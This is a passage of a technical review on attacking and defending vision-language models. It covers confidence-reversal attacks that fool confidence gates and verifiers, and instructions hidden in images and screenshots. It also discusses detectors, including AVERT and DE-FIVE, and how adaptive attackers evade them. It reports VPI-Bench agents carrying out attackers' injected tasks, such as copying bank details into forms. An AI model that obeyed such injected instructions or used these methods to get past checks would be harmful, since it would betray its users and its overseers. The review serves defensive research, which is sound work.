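Fares and colleagues describe accuracy as high even when the attacker knows every encoder, but with a single encoder it was about what guessing would achieve on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Every figure is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests the test involved about twenty images, so differences of 0.05 or 0.10 mean little. The adaptive attacks were less effective than ordinary ones in that they produced descriptions further from the attacker's target. More encoders probably make the attacker's job harder, but a test this small can't show how much harder it would be for someone willing to work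 on it for weeks.

### Newer detectors

Work since 2024 has mostly tried to extract richer signals from the model. An attacked image can produce a confident prediction, so *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares the image with a bank of general text prompts, separate from the labels the model is choosing among. For a CLIP-style model, this gives a list of similarities, s(x), with one entry per prompt.

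A small classifier then uses several properties of the list, including whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much the list changes when the image is slightly altered. Vashagh and Razavi-Far calculate this last property as the average of ‖s(x) − s(a(x))‖ over a set of mild transformations a. The detector did better than ones based on distances between image embeddings, and it kept much of its performance on attacks it wasn't trained on. They also examined attackers who knew about the detector. Their method is for models that match images with text, so it can't directly replace PIP in a VLM that writes answers.

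Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, return to uncertainty, but split it in two. They treat each feature entering the model's final layer as evidence for or against each possible output. Conflict is high when there is strong evidence on both sides, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence at all. For a single possible output with total evidence a in favour and b against, the conflict is

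(1 − e⁻ᵃ)(1 − e⁻ᵇ)

If a and b are both 2, the conflict is 0.75. If b falls to 0.1, the conflict drops to 0.08. An ordinary probability can't distinguish strong disagreement from a lack of information, because either can produce a middling value.

The method needs no training and runs the model only once. Huang and colleagues tested it on four open VLMs and four kinds of failure: hallucinations, jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar kinds of image. The two scores improved AUROC over strong existing methods by 10.4% and 7.5% in relative terms. Hallucinations tended to have high conflict scores, and unfamiliar images high ignorance scores. Because the method responds to all four kinds of failure, it is useful as a general warning, but users couldn't conclude from a high score that somebody had tampered with the image. The scores also come from the same layer that produces the answer,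 so an attacker with the model's weights could try to lower them while changing the answer.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Nearly all these tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but in practice almost every image people upload is clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million images, of which 100 are attacked, and that its detector catches 95% of the attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

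| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

About one alarm in 527 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, one-hundredth of PIP's best result. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but even that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms here.

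Overall accuracy is misleading when almost all images are clean. Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck's detection accuracy improves as the share of clean images rises to 99.9%, but at that share, a detector that never flagged an image would be 99.9% accurate.

One way to reduce false alarms is to run further checks on the flagged images. Zhang and colleagues added two more probe questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own classifier, and flagged an ImageNet photograph only if all three classifiers did. If each classifier wrongly flagged 10% of clean images and their errors were independent, all three would flag only 0.1% of clean images. The actual figure was about 6%, and the share of attacks caught fell from 94% to 90%. The classifiers were evidently making many of their mistakes on the same photographs, so a second check would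 help more if it worked on a different principle. MirrorCheck might be one candidate. It takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a faster, slightly less accurate setting, so checking the 50,090 flagged images in the example would take between 17 hours and 9 days on a single graphics card.

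## An attack that reverses confidence and leaves the answer unchanged

A perturbation can do harm without changing a model's answer. Developers increasingly use VLMs with a confidence gate, a rule that accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the question to a person or declines to answer. This can work well when there is no attacker, since answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones on most of the degraded food photographs. But an attacker who can change the confidence alone can make the gate accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Comparing the model's answers on the original and altered images would not reveal the attack, because the answers are the same.

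### Confidence attacks on image classifiers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrated such an attack on image classifiers. A classifier that separates cats from dogs is least confident about images near the boundary between the two classes. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves wrongly classified images further from it. The classifier's accuracy stays the same because none of its predicted labels change.

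The paper's example is a lender whose model approves only the applicants it is most confident will repay. An attacker could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default, and a lender that monitored only accuracy would not detect the attack.

EfficientNet, one of the classifiers they tested, correctly classified 77.67% of ImageNet photographs both before and after the attack. Before the attack, the error rate among accepted predictions was 6.9%, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. With an attack budget of 0.005, or a little over 1/255, that rate rose to 55%, and nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

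That attacker had full access to the model. Another attacker could see only the model's labels and computed the perturbations on ten other networks. This raised the error rate to 18.5% with the same budget and to 30% with a budget ten times larger. Averaging the outputs of five networks gave some protection but didn't stop the attack. Both attackers had to know which predictions were correct, though they could use a more accurate model to make a good guess.

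*Calibration Attacks* (2024) later widened the range of these attacks on classifiers. It describes four kinds, including ones that make a model overconfident, underconfident or randomly confident without changing the labels it predicts.

### The attack on vision-language models

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to models that write their answers. The attacker has full access to the model and can change each colour value by up to 8/255, but every word of the answer must stay the same. The researchers regenerated each answer from the altered image and excluded any that differed, which removed only 41 of 12,000. By one perceptual measure, the perturbations are comparable to cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it, though a person looking closely can see them in a minority of images.

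The study covers four open models and three sets of questions about photographs: GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. For each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, or cells, the researchers chose 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong. They then attacked seven confidence readouts, meaning seven ways of computing a confidence score:

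- answer probability
- P(IK), a hidden-state probe applied at the end of the question, before the model answers
- SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe applied at the end of the answer
- two versions of a method that measures how stable the answer is when the model's internal activations change slightly
- FULL, which combines the individual readouts
- COUPLED, a probe limited to activation patterns that help determine the words of the answer

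When the attacker knew which answers were right, 83 of the 84 profiles (seven readouts in each of 12 cells) fell below an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the range of median AUROCs across the three benchmarks.

| Model | Clean images | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
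| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

An AUROC near zero means that wrong answers almost always get higher confidence than right ones, which is worse for a gate than having no information.

The last column is closer to what a real attacker could do, but it covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA. This attacker lowers the model's confidence where it was originally high and raises it where it was low. Both readouts fell below chance in every cell. The effect is weaker because the original confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. For InternVL on GQA, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.81, so completely reversing its ranking would lower that only to 0.19, and the attack lowered it to 0.29. A more accurate confidence score would therefore also make this kind of attack more effective.

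### Pairs with the same answer and pairs with different answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the attacked AUROC into two parts, which helps show where the one surviving profile resisted the attack. An AUROC averages over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each profile has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs.

Now separate the pairs in which both answers have the same text from those in which the text differs. Let w be the share of pairs with the same text, A_same the AUROC for those pairs alone, and A_cross the AUROC for the other pairs. The attacked AUROC, A_adv, is then

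A_adv = w·A_same + (1 − w)·A_cross

The surviving profile is COUPLED for Molmo on POPE, where w is 0.525, A_same is 0.567 and A_cross is 0.467:

0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 ≈ 0.298 + 0.222 = 0.520

A_same measures how well confidence separates, for example, a correct "yes" from an incorrect "yes". The two answers have the same text, so the readout can separate them only by using other information about the question and image. A_cross covers pairs such as a correct "no" and an incorrect "yes", where a readout could do fairly well just because the model is more often right when it answers "no".

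The attacker can reverse a pair with the same text only if the two answers' possible score ranges overlap. For InternVL on POPE, COUPLED's score ranges overlapped in 99.8% of these pairs, and A_same fell to 0.002. For Molmo on POPE, they overlapped in only 35.9%. Molmo's ranges also overlapped relatively little on GQA and VQAv2, but few pairs there had the same text, so the low A_cross brought the total down to 0.29 on GQA and 0.25 on VQAv2.

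The equation holds for any set of scores, so it can't explain why Molmo's scores moved so little. The profile survived the attack, but its 95% confidence interval (0.483 to 0.557) includes chance. A baseline that uses only the answer text, scoring it by how often that text was right on other questions, reached 0.587 in the same cell. None of the 84 profiles beat this baseline under attack.

### How much the unchanged answer constrains

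A model can answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question whether it gives that word a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, so it isn't surprising that an attacker can change the probability without changing the answer.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore also limited how far the attack could shift the probabilities of all possible next words. They measured the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With a limit of 0.2 at each position in the answer, SAPLMA still fell below chance in all 12 cells, and its drop in AUROC was on average 62% as large as the original drop. With a limit of 0.05, the drop was 36% as large as the original, and SAPLMA fell below chance in only four cells. These tests used 100 to 150 questions per cell.

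Gemma gives the strongest evidence that confidence can change separately from the answer. Under the looser limit, its sampled answers for attacked and clean images were statistically indistinguishable, yet 83 to 93% of the drop remained. For the other three models, the same limit still allowed noticeable changes in the sampled answers.

### The cost to a confidence gate

To estimate the practical damage, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used FULL to accept or reject answers, with a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. They kept the same threshold under attack. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, an attack aimed at answer probability switched 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted.

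Half the answers in the test were wrong. The models normally make fewer errors, so the researchers also adjusted the results to each model's usual error rate. The table shows the accuracy of accepted answers in four of the 12 cells after that adjustment.

| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, clean images | Gate, attack on answer probability | Gate, attack on the gate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
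| InternVL, POPE | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA, GQA | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Molmo, POPE | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, GQA | 75.2% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 56.5% |

The attack on answer probability made the gate worse than no gate in eight of the 12 cells, and the attack on the gate did so in all 12. These figures are for an attacker who alters every image and knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't report how much an attacker without that knowledge would damage the gate.

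Someone submitting their own photograph often knows the right answer, but this attack can only raise confidence in a mistake the model already makes. To get a particular false answer past the confidence check, the attacker would have to combine it with an attack that changes the answer.

### Attempts at repair

Khanmohammadi and colleagues first tried to make probes resist the attack by training them to separate right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty when a probe's score moved under attack. For Gemma on POPE, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The heaviest penalty gave 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack, so the probe became more robust but much less informative.

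The researchers defined success in advance as beating an answer-text baseline on clean images and exceeding 0.55 under attack. No probe did both. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, reached 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. A probe can't change the activations it receives, so it can resist the attack only by ignoring the patterns that the attack changes. Those patterns evidently carry much of the information about correctness. In 11 of the 12 cells, the researchers trained the probes against a weaker attack than the one in the final test, so training against a stronger attack might give better results. They did not retrain the VLM itself.

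They also gave the question, image and answer to a second VLM, the verifier, and asked it to judge whether the answer was correct. The table shows averages over nine pairs of models for which they could calculate the verifier's gradients exactly.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.688 |
| None; the attack targets only the first model | 0.589 |
| Sees only whether the verifier accepts the answer | 0.620 |
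| Sees the verifier's confidence score, 600 queries | 0.496 |
| Full access | 0.223 |

The verifier helps as long as the attacker has no access to it. On images that reduced the first model's readout to about 0.05, the verifiers stayed above chance on average. Part of the drop from 0.688 to 0.589 comes from the scoring, which uses the true labels to pick the most damaging of several images for each question. This probably also explains why an attacker with no access seems to do better than one who sees the verifier's decisions.

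An attacker who can see a verifier's confidence scores removes nearly all of its benefit, so a developer who uses one should keep the scores private. The verifiers were already weaker than most internal readouts before the attack. The verifiers that best withstood repeated queries were the most confident on clean images, because a small perturbation could not move their scores past the threshold.

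Cleaning up the image helped only partly. After strong JPEG compression, the attacker could still move P(IK) over 38 to 76% of the original range, and the compression changed 3 to 36% of the model's answers. Adding random noise and averaging the results seemed to work, but this was another defence that failed once the attacker adapted to it. For LLaVA on GQA, SAPLMA fell from 0.784 under the ordinary attack to 0.200 when the attack took the noise into account.

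### Where the attack is weaker or untested

The four models have 2 to 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems, and the attacker needs their weights. Perturbations computed on one VLM lowered that model's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but lowered another's by at most 0.05. Keeping the weights private therefore seems to protect well against this version of the attack. However, Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single model, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv used ten networks to attack a classifier they couldn't inspect. Perturbations computed on several VLMs might transfer better to others.

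Longer answers are harder to attack because the attacker has to keep many more words unchanged. When the models wrote long answers, the hidden-state probes for InternVL and LLaVA kept AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62, not far below their clean values of 0.62 to 0.70. But the probes for Molmo and Gemma fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The researchers compared the models' size, design, usual answer length and sensitivity to noise, and none of these explained why the two pairs of models differed.

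The study did not attack methods that compare many sampled answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods, semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty. Both group answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, as Uncertainty-o does. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, while VL-Uncertainty alters the image and question.

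The results for Gemma suggest that such methods could sometimes help. Its sampled answers barely changed under the looser limit on probabilities, so semantic entropy would presumably have stayed about the same while SAPLMA's ranking reversed. But an attacker could target the samples instead. Lowering the probability of the model's usual answer makes other answers appear more often, and Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked on classifiers that combine several runs. Sampling may make the attack harder, but it may not prevent it.

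### Certified and conformal methods

Some methods offer mathematical guarantees about uncertainty under attack. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that combine predictions for many noisy copies of an image. Existing proofs show that these classifiers' predicted label can't change within a certain distance of the original image, and that their confidence must stay between two bounds. Emde and colleagues use these bounds to calculate how bad calibration could become.

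For example, suppose the confidence is 0.8 and no permitted attack can move it below 0.6 or above 0.9. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst possible squared difference for this answer is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

The protected distance is small. Emde and colleagues measure it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Even with their best training method, the estimated worst-case calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 10% at a distance of 0.05 to 47% at a distance of 1. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.7 for one of these tiny photographs and about 54 for an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels.

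Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, calculate a similar bound for existing medical image classifiers without retraining them, at a distance of 0.1. They use the slope of the confidence at the original image to approximate how far confidence could move. On data like that used to set the bounds, 90 to 99% of the bounds held under attack, so the method is useful but doesn't provide a strict guarantee. They call it an exploratory first step.

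Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. A developer takes images with known labels and finds the score threshold that, say, 90% of the true labels pass. For a new image, the system returns every label that passes. The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets.

This guarantee requires new images to be statistically like the ones used to set the threshold, and an attack breaks that condition. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) restores the guarantee for perturbations up to a chosen size by allowing for the worst change such a perturbation could make to a label's score. This makes the sets larger, though still smaller than those from earlier robust methods. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction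 Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead sets the threshold using attacked images, which kept coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths.

Coverage is also an average, so some sets are always allowed to miss the true label. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) doesn't guarantee that if an image's set contained the true label before an attack, its set will still contain it afterwards. Developers can use conformal methods to limit a VLM's rate of unsupported claims by having it decline to answer, but *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) notes that a model that refuses four out of five questions is of limited use.

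None of these methods guarantees that right answers will have higher confidence than wrong ones, which is what a gate needs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that if no permitted perturbation could move any score by more than γ, a right answer that started more than 2γ above a wrong one would always stay above it. For P(IK) with InternVL on GQA, γ would have to be at most about 0.096 to guarantee that the readout beat the answer-text baseline, but the attack moved scores by 0.318 on average.

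Movements exceeded the limit in 83 of the 84 profiles. The exception was answer probability for Gemma on GQA, which was already below the baseline on clean images. This condition covers the worst case for every image, so a readout can still be useful without meeting it, but no readout in the study provided that guarantee.

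## Instructions hidden in images and screenshots

A confidence score may not expose a prompt injection, because it estimates whether an answer is right, and the model may be carrying out the attacker's instruction correctly. Attackers can put an instruction in an image as text that the model reads, such as a pop-up on a web page. They can also compute a perturbation or patch that makes the model produce the attacker's words without any readable instruction in the image. A detector that works on one type of attack often won't work on the other.

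### Confidence in an injected answer

There is a good argument that a model's uncertainty can't reveal an injection. The probability of an answer depends on the whole input, including the attacker's instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a pop-up tells the model to reply with a link. Any uncertainty about which request to follow probably appears at the first token, because once the model has started writing the link, the rest is nearly certain. If the first token of a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.96, which looks normal.

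Computed attacks make this worse, because the attacker usually searches for the pixels that give the target text the highest probability. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, trained image patches to make models write terminal commands, and stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. If this is the usual loss, the average of −log p over the target tokens, the model gave each token of the attacker's command a probability of about 99%. An image can also change which task the model carries out, even when the user's typed request stays the same. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, achieved this in 66% of attempts without access to the target model.

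The opposing argument is that an injected answer depends on whatever the attacker added, which may have little to do with the user's question, while a true description of a street scene draws on that question and on evidence throughout the photograph. The injected answer's probability might therefore be high at first but fall sharply when software removes that addition or varies the input.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both arguments in *DE-FIVE*. They used photographs perturbed so that the model still answers the user's question, but in a way the attacker chose, such as in another language, with a political slant or with added spam. They compared their own detector, described below, with several existing ones. The table shows AUROCs for separating attacked images from clean ones.

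| Detector | What it measures | LLaVA-1.6 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model finds a text | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MirrorCheck | Whether a picture drawn from the model's description resembles the original | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| JailGuard | Whether the output changes when the input does | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| DE-FIVE | Frequency patterns and image embeddings | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. It equals 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the text becomes less expected. Zhong and colleagues class it as an uncertainty-based score and group it with methods that analyse the model's text output, but they don't say how they calculated it. If they calculated it on the answers, then the model is often measurably less certain of injected answers than of normal ones,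 and the first argument is too strong.

How well perplexity detects an injection can depend on the attacker's goal. On LLaVA-1.6, its AUROC was 0.92 when the injection added spam but only 0.62 when it changed the formality of the answer. This may be because an advert is unusual in a description of a photograph, while a formal description is ordinary English. On Phi-3, however, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for all five kinds of injection.

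This one baseline is weak evidence for using output uncertainty as an alarm. Zhong and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, and their test set had only 25 clean images, too few to learn much about false alarms.

JailGuard's low scores are evidence against simply varying the input. To work, the variation has to change an injected answer much more than a clean one, and part of the problem may be that clean answers vary too. Even without an attacker, Uncertainty-o, the consistency test by Zhang and colleagues, had an AUROC of only 0.56 for detecting GPT-4o's hallucinations on one image benchmark.

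### How AVERT tests an answer

In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to disturb the answer more selectively by changing the values, the vectors that each attention head extracts from the image tokens and passes on to the text. They first compared attacked images with their clean originals and calculated the average change in the values across all image tokens. Removing the direction of that change from the values stopped 90% of one family of attacks and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped only 8%.

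A defender doesn't have the clean original, so AVERT compares each image with what is typical of clean ones:

1. The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. For each attention head, the software calculates the average output μ on this input and a matrix C that records how much energy the output has in each direction. It compares them with the averages for 273 clean images, μ̄ and B. (B also includes a small constant.) The first suspicious direction is w = B⁻¹(μ − μ̄), the shift away from the clean average, with extra weight on directions that clean images rarely use.
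3. The software then gives any direction u an anomaly score, λ(u) = (uᵀCu) / (uᵀBu). If clean images typically have an energy of 2 along u and this image has 50, the score is 25. The highest-scoring directions join w to form what Nguyen and colleagues call the anomalous value subspace. It takes up 16 to 64 of each head's 128 dimensions, depending on the model.
4. The software removes these directions from the values of the image tokens and recalculates the probability of the answer the model has already given. It finds the three tokens whose log-probability fell most and averages their falls. This is the likelihood collapse.
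5. It also recalculates the probability of the answer's first four tokens after replacing the user's question with unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?" The average change in log-probability is the question independence.
6. If either score reaches its threshold, the model writes a new answer with the suspicious directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

The tests in steps 4 and 5 are needed because the suspicious directions also contain legitimate information, especially about text in the image, so removing them every time would make the model worse at reading documents. The question test uses an irrelevant question, like PIP's clock question, but measures the probability of the answer instead of attention.

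For Qwen2-VL, the threshold for likelihood collapse is 3.59 in natural logarithms, so AVERT flags an answer when its three worst-hit tokens become, on average, about 36 times less probable. The threshold for question independence is −1.98, so AVERT also flags an answer whose opening tokens keep at least 14% of their probability when the question is replaced with an irrelevant sum. An ordinary answer such as "The sky looks clear and sunny" should become much less likely after the sum, but a fixed string that the attacker forces on the model, whatever the user asks, may remain almost as likely.

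Setting these thresholds requires no attack examples. Nguyen and colleagues set them using the model's own answers to 1,086 questions about clean images, aiming to flag at most 5% of such answers. They did use attacks to compare possible forms of the test and to choose how many directions to remove. On all their development data, the tests flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers.

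They then tested AVERT on four sets of attacks. ImgHijack forces the model to write a fixed string or to leak the user's question through an email tool. VMA has five goals, including false refusals and strings of nonsense. Self-interpreting images make the model add spam or a malicious link to an otherwise helpful answer. The last set makes the model add a tool call the user didn't request, such as one that deletes the user's emails. The table gives the average success rate over the four sets and the share of its usual score that each model kept on 13 ordinary benchmarks.

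| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, AVERT | Usual score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.3% | 98.5% |

AVERT cut ImgHijack's success rate from 95.2% to 1.7% on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, but 20% of the attacks still worked in one setting with a large perturbation.

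DiffPure, which redraws every image with a diffusion model, stopped all the attacks on the four models in the table. But it erased fine text along with the perturbations, and the scores of three of the four models fell to less than 70% of their usual level. A consistency test that compared answers before and after redrawing would presumably flag many untampered documents, because losing the fine text would change the answers.

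A defence called ECSO has the model check whether its own answer is harmful and answer again if it is. Between 73% and 90% of attacks still succeeded, because an advert or a caption for a different picture isn't the kind of harmful answer ECSO checks for.

These results support the second argument, at least for perturbations. AVERT uses answer probability, but only by comparing it across conditions. An injected answer may have a very high probability in the ordinary run, but it differs from a genuine answer in how much of that probability remains when AVERT removes the anomalous directions or the user's question.

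Stopping the injection doesn't always give the user a correct answer. In 60 to 70% of cases, depending on the model, the repaired answer for an attacked image matched what the user should have received. In one example, the user asked what breed the dog was in a photograph of a baseball player. On the clean image, the model replied that there was no dog, but after the repair, it called the dog a dachshund.

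Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AVERT works, but only on Qwen2-VL. In one attack, the injected text had to survive the removal of the suspicious directions. This attack succeeded against AVERT in 26% of trials with images meant to work for any question, and in 23% with images made for a single question.

Another attack also tried to keep both scores below their thresholds. The version meant to work with any question then never succeeded, even on the undefended model. Of 48 images made for a single question, 8 worked without a defence and 7 with AVERT. The tests therefore stopped hardly any of the attacks that worked while keeping the scores low, and the protection came from how hard such attacks were to make. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a trade-off that the attacker can't easily avoid. But dropout detectors also seemed to hold up against a first adaptive attack,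 and a test of 48 images on one model doesn't rule out a better one.

False alarms matter less for AVERT than for a detector that issues warnings. If attacks are rare, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would issue mostly false warnings, whereas a false alarm in AVERT only makes the model rewrite an answer, usually without much harm. AVERT roughly doubles the time per question. It also replaces the answer silently, so the user wouldn't learn of the attack unless the developer added a notice.

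### Inspecting the image before the model answers

DE-FIVE tries to detect the attack from the image, whatever the model goes on to answer. Its first part needs no access to the VLM. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. Zhong and colleagues expect perturbations to disturb this mixture, and average two features to measure the disturbance:

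- the energy in the high frequencies divided by the energy in the low ones
- Σ q log q, where q is each frequency's share of the total, which indicates how widely the image is spread over the spectrum

On LLaVA-1.6, averaging the two features gave an AUROC of 0.87, better than perplexity's 0.80. The second feature contributed most of this, with an AUROC of 0.83 alone, compared with 0.67 for the first.

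The second part uses the VLM's image encoder. It makes 50 copies of the image, hides a random 99% of each, averages their embeddings and subtracts the embedding of the full image. The difference shows how the encoder's output changes when most of the image is hidden. The software measures the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for 32 known attacked images, and a high similarity suggests an attack. This part alone reached 0.92, and a weighted sum of both parts reached the 0.95 in the table.

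DE-FIVE therefore needs some attack examples, although it doesn't train a classifier on them. Zhong and colleagues also chose the weights that gave the best detection results, using different weights for injections and for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. A defender wouldn't know which kind of attack to expect, but using the jailbreak weights on injections lowers the AUROC only from 0.954 to 0.950.

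A bigger concern is that the clean images for the injection test were 25 ordinary photographs. A screenshot full of sharp black letters has a very different spectrum from a photograph, so a threshold that suits photographs might flag clean screenshots. Zhong and colleagues also did not test an attacker who shaped the perturbation to keep its spectrum normal.

DE-FIVE and AVERT also test for different things. DE-FIVE estimates whether someone altered the image, so it could flag an attack that didn't change the model's answer. AVERT tests whether the answer depends on something anomalous. An operator would need DE-FIVE's kind of evidence to block suspicious uploads and AVERT's kind to protect a particular answer.

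Neither study covers instructions in readable text. A pop-up in ordinary type is normal image content, and nothing about its pixels need be unusual.

### Readable text and embedding distance

One proposed warning signal for readable text in an image is how closely the image's embedding matches the embedding of the words. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested this signal with 1,000 harmful requests. They rendered each request as black text on a white background in 12 font sizes and told the models to follow the instructions in the image. These tests are closer to jailbreaks than to injections, because the user asks the model to follow the text. The commercial models ran with their providers' guardrails turned off.

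The distance is

d = ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖

where a is the embedding of the image and b is the embedding of the text. It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. The researchers calculated it with two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, and correlated the average distance at each font size with the share of requests that the VLM fulfilled. A strongly negative correlation means that success was higher where the distance was smaller.

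| Model | Success, 6-pixel text | Best success with an image | Success, typed text | Correlation, JinaCLIP | Correlation, Qwen3-VL-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% | −0.795 | −0.843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% | −0.725 | −0.812 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% | −0.714 | −0.899 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% | −0.799 | −0.934 |

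These strong correlations seem to reflect mainly whether the models could read the text. Success rates rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off, while the distance kept shrinking. Between 10 and 28 pixels, JinaCLIP's distance fell from 1.192 to 1.090, but GPT-4o's success rate went from 6.4% to 5.7% and Mistral's from 73.5% to 74.5%.

The distance is also a poor predictor of which requests will work. Prompts from a jailbreak method called GPTFuzz were closer to their images, on average, than prompts from another called TAP (1.07 against 1.12). GPT-4o fulfilled none of the GPTFuzz requests and 38.4% of the TAP requests.

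Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that embedding distance could help detect attacks while an agent is running. Calculating it requires knowing the words, so the detector would first have to transcribe the image. A small distance would show only that the words are legible, as they also are in a harmless menu or invoice. The detector would still need another way to judge whether the words are an instruction and whether the user wanted the model to follow it.

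The same study shows why mild changes to the image won't expose readable instructions. Moderate blur lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral only from 74.5% to 73.5%. Heavy blur cut the rate against Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%, but it would also make legitimate text hard to read. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for Claude and Mistral but didn't change it for GPT-4o. Changing what the text says, as QuISE does with misleading labels, seems a more promising test than changing how it looks.

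### Agents that work from screenshots

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the model can act. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses a click, keystroke or command, and receives a new screenshot. It can often read files and run programs. A browser-use agent works only inside a web browser.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on 306 cases. In each, a user asks for something harmless, such as buying glasses at the lowest price, and leaves the agent to work alone. The agent visits a copy of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service or an email inbox, where it encounters an instruction from the attacker, such as to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form. A person watching the screen would easily spot the instruction.

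Three language models read each agent's log and voted on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed the task. Their votes matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions. The table shows how often five of the eight agents completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messages | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
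| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100% | 98% | 96% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96% | 84% | 84% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96% | 84% | 96% | 77% | 50% |

These models are now old, and their successors may behave quite differently. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer use to protections in Anthropic's agent software, which the browser agents lacked. That may be part of the explanation, but the computer-use and browser agents also faced different tasks. The browser agents could read the injected text in the page's code as well as see it on the screen, so their results don't isolate the effect of images.

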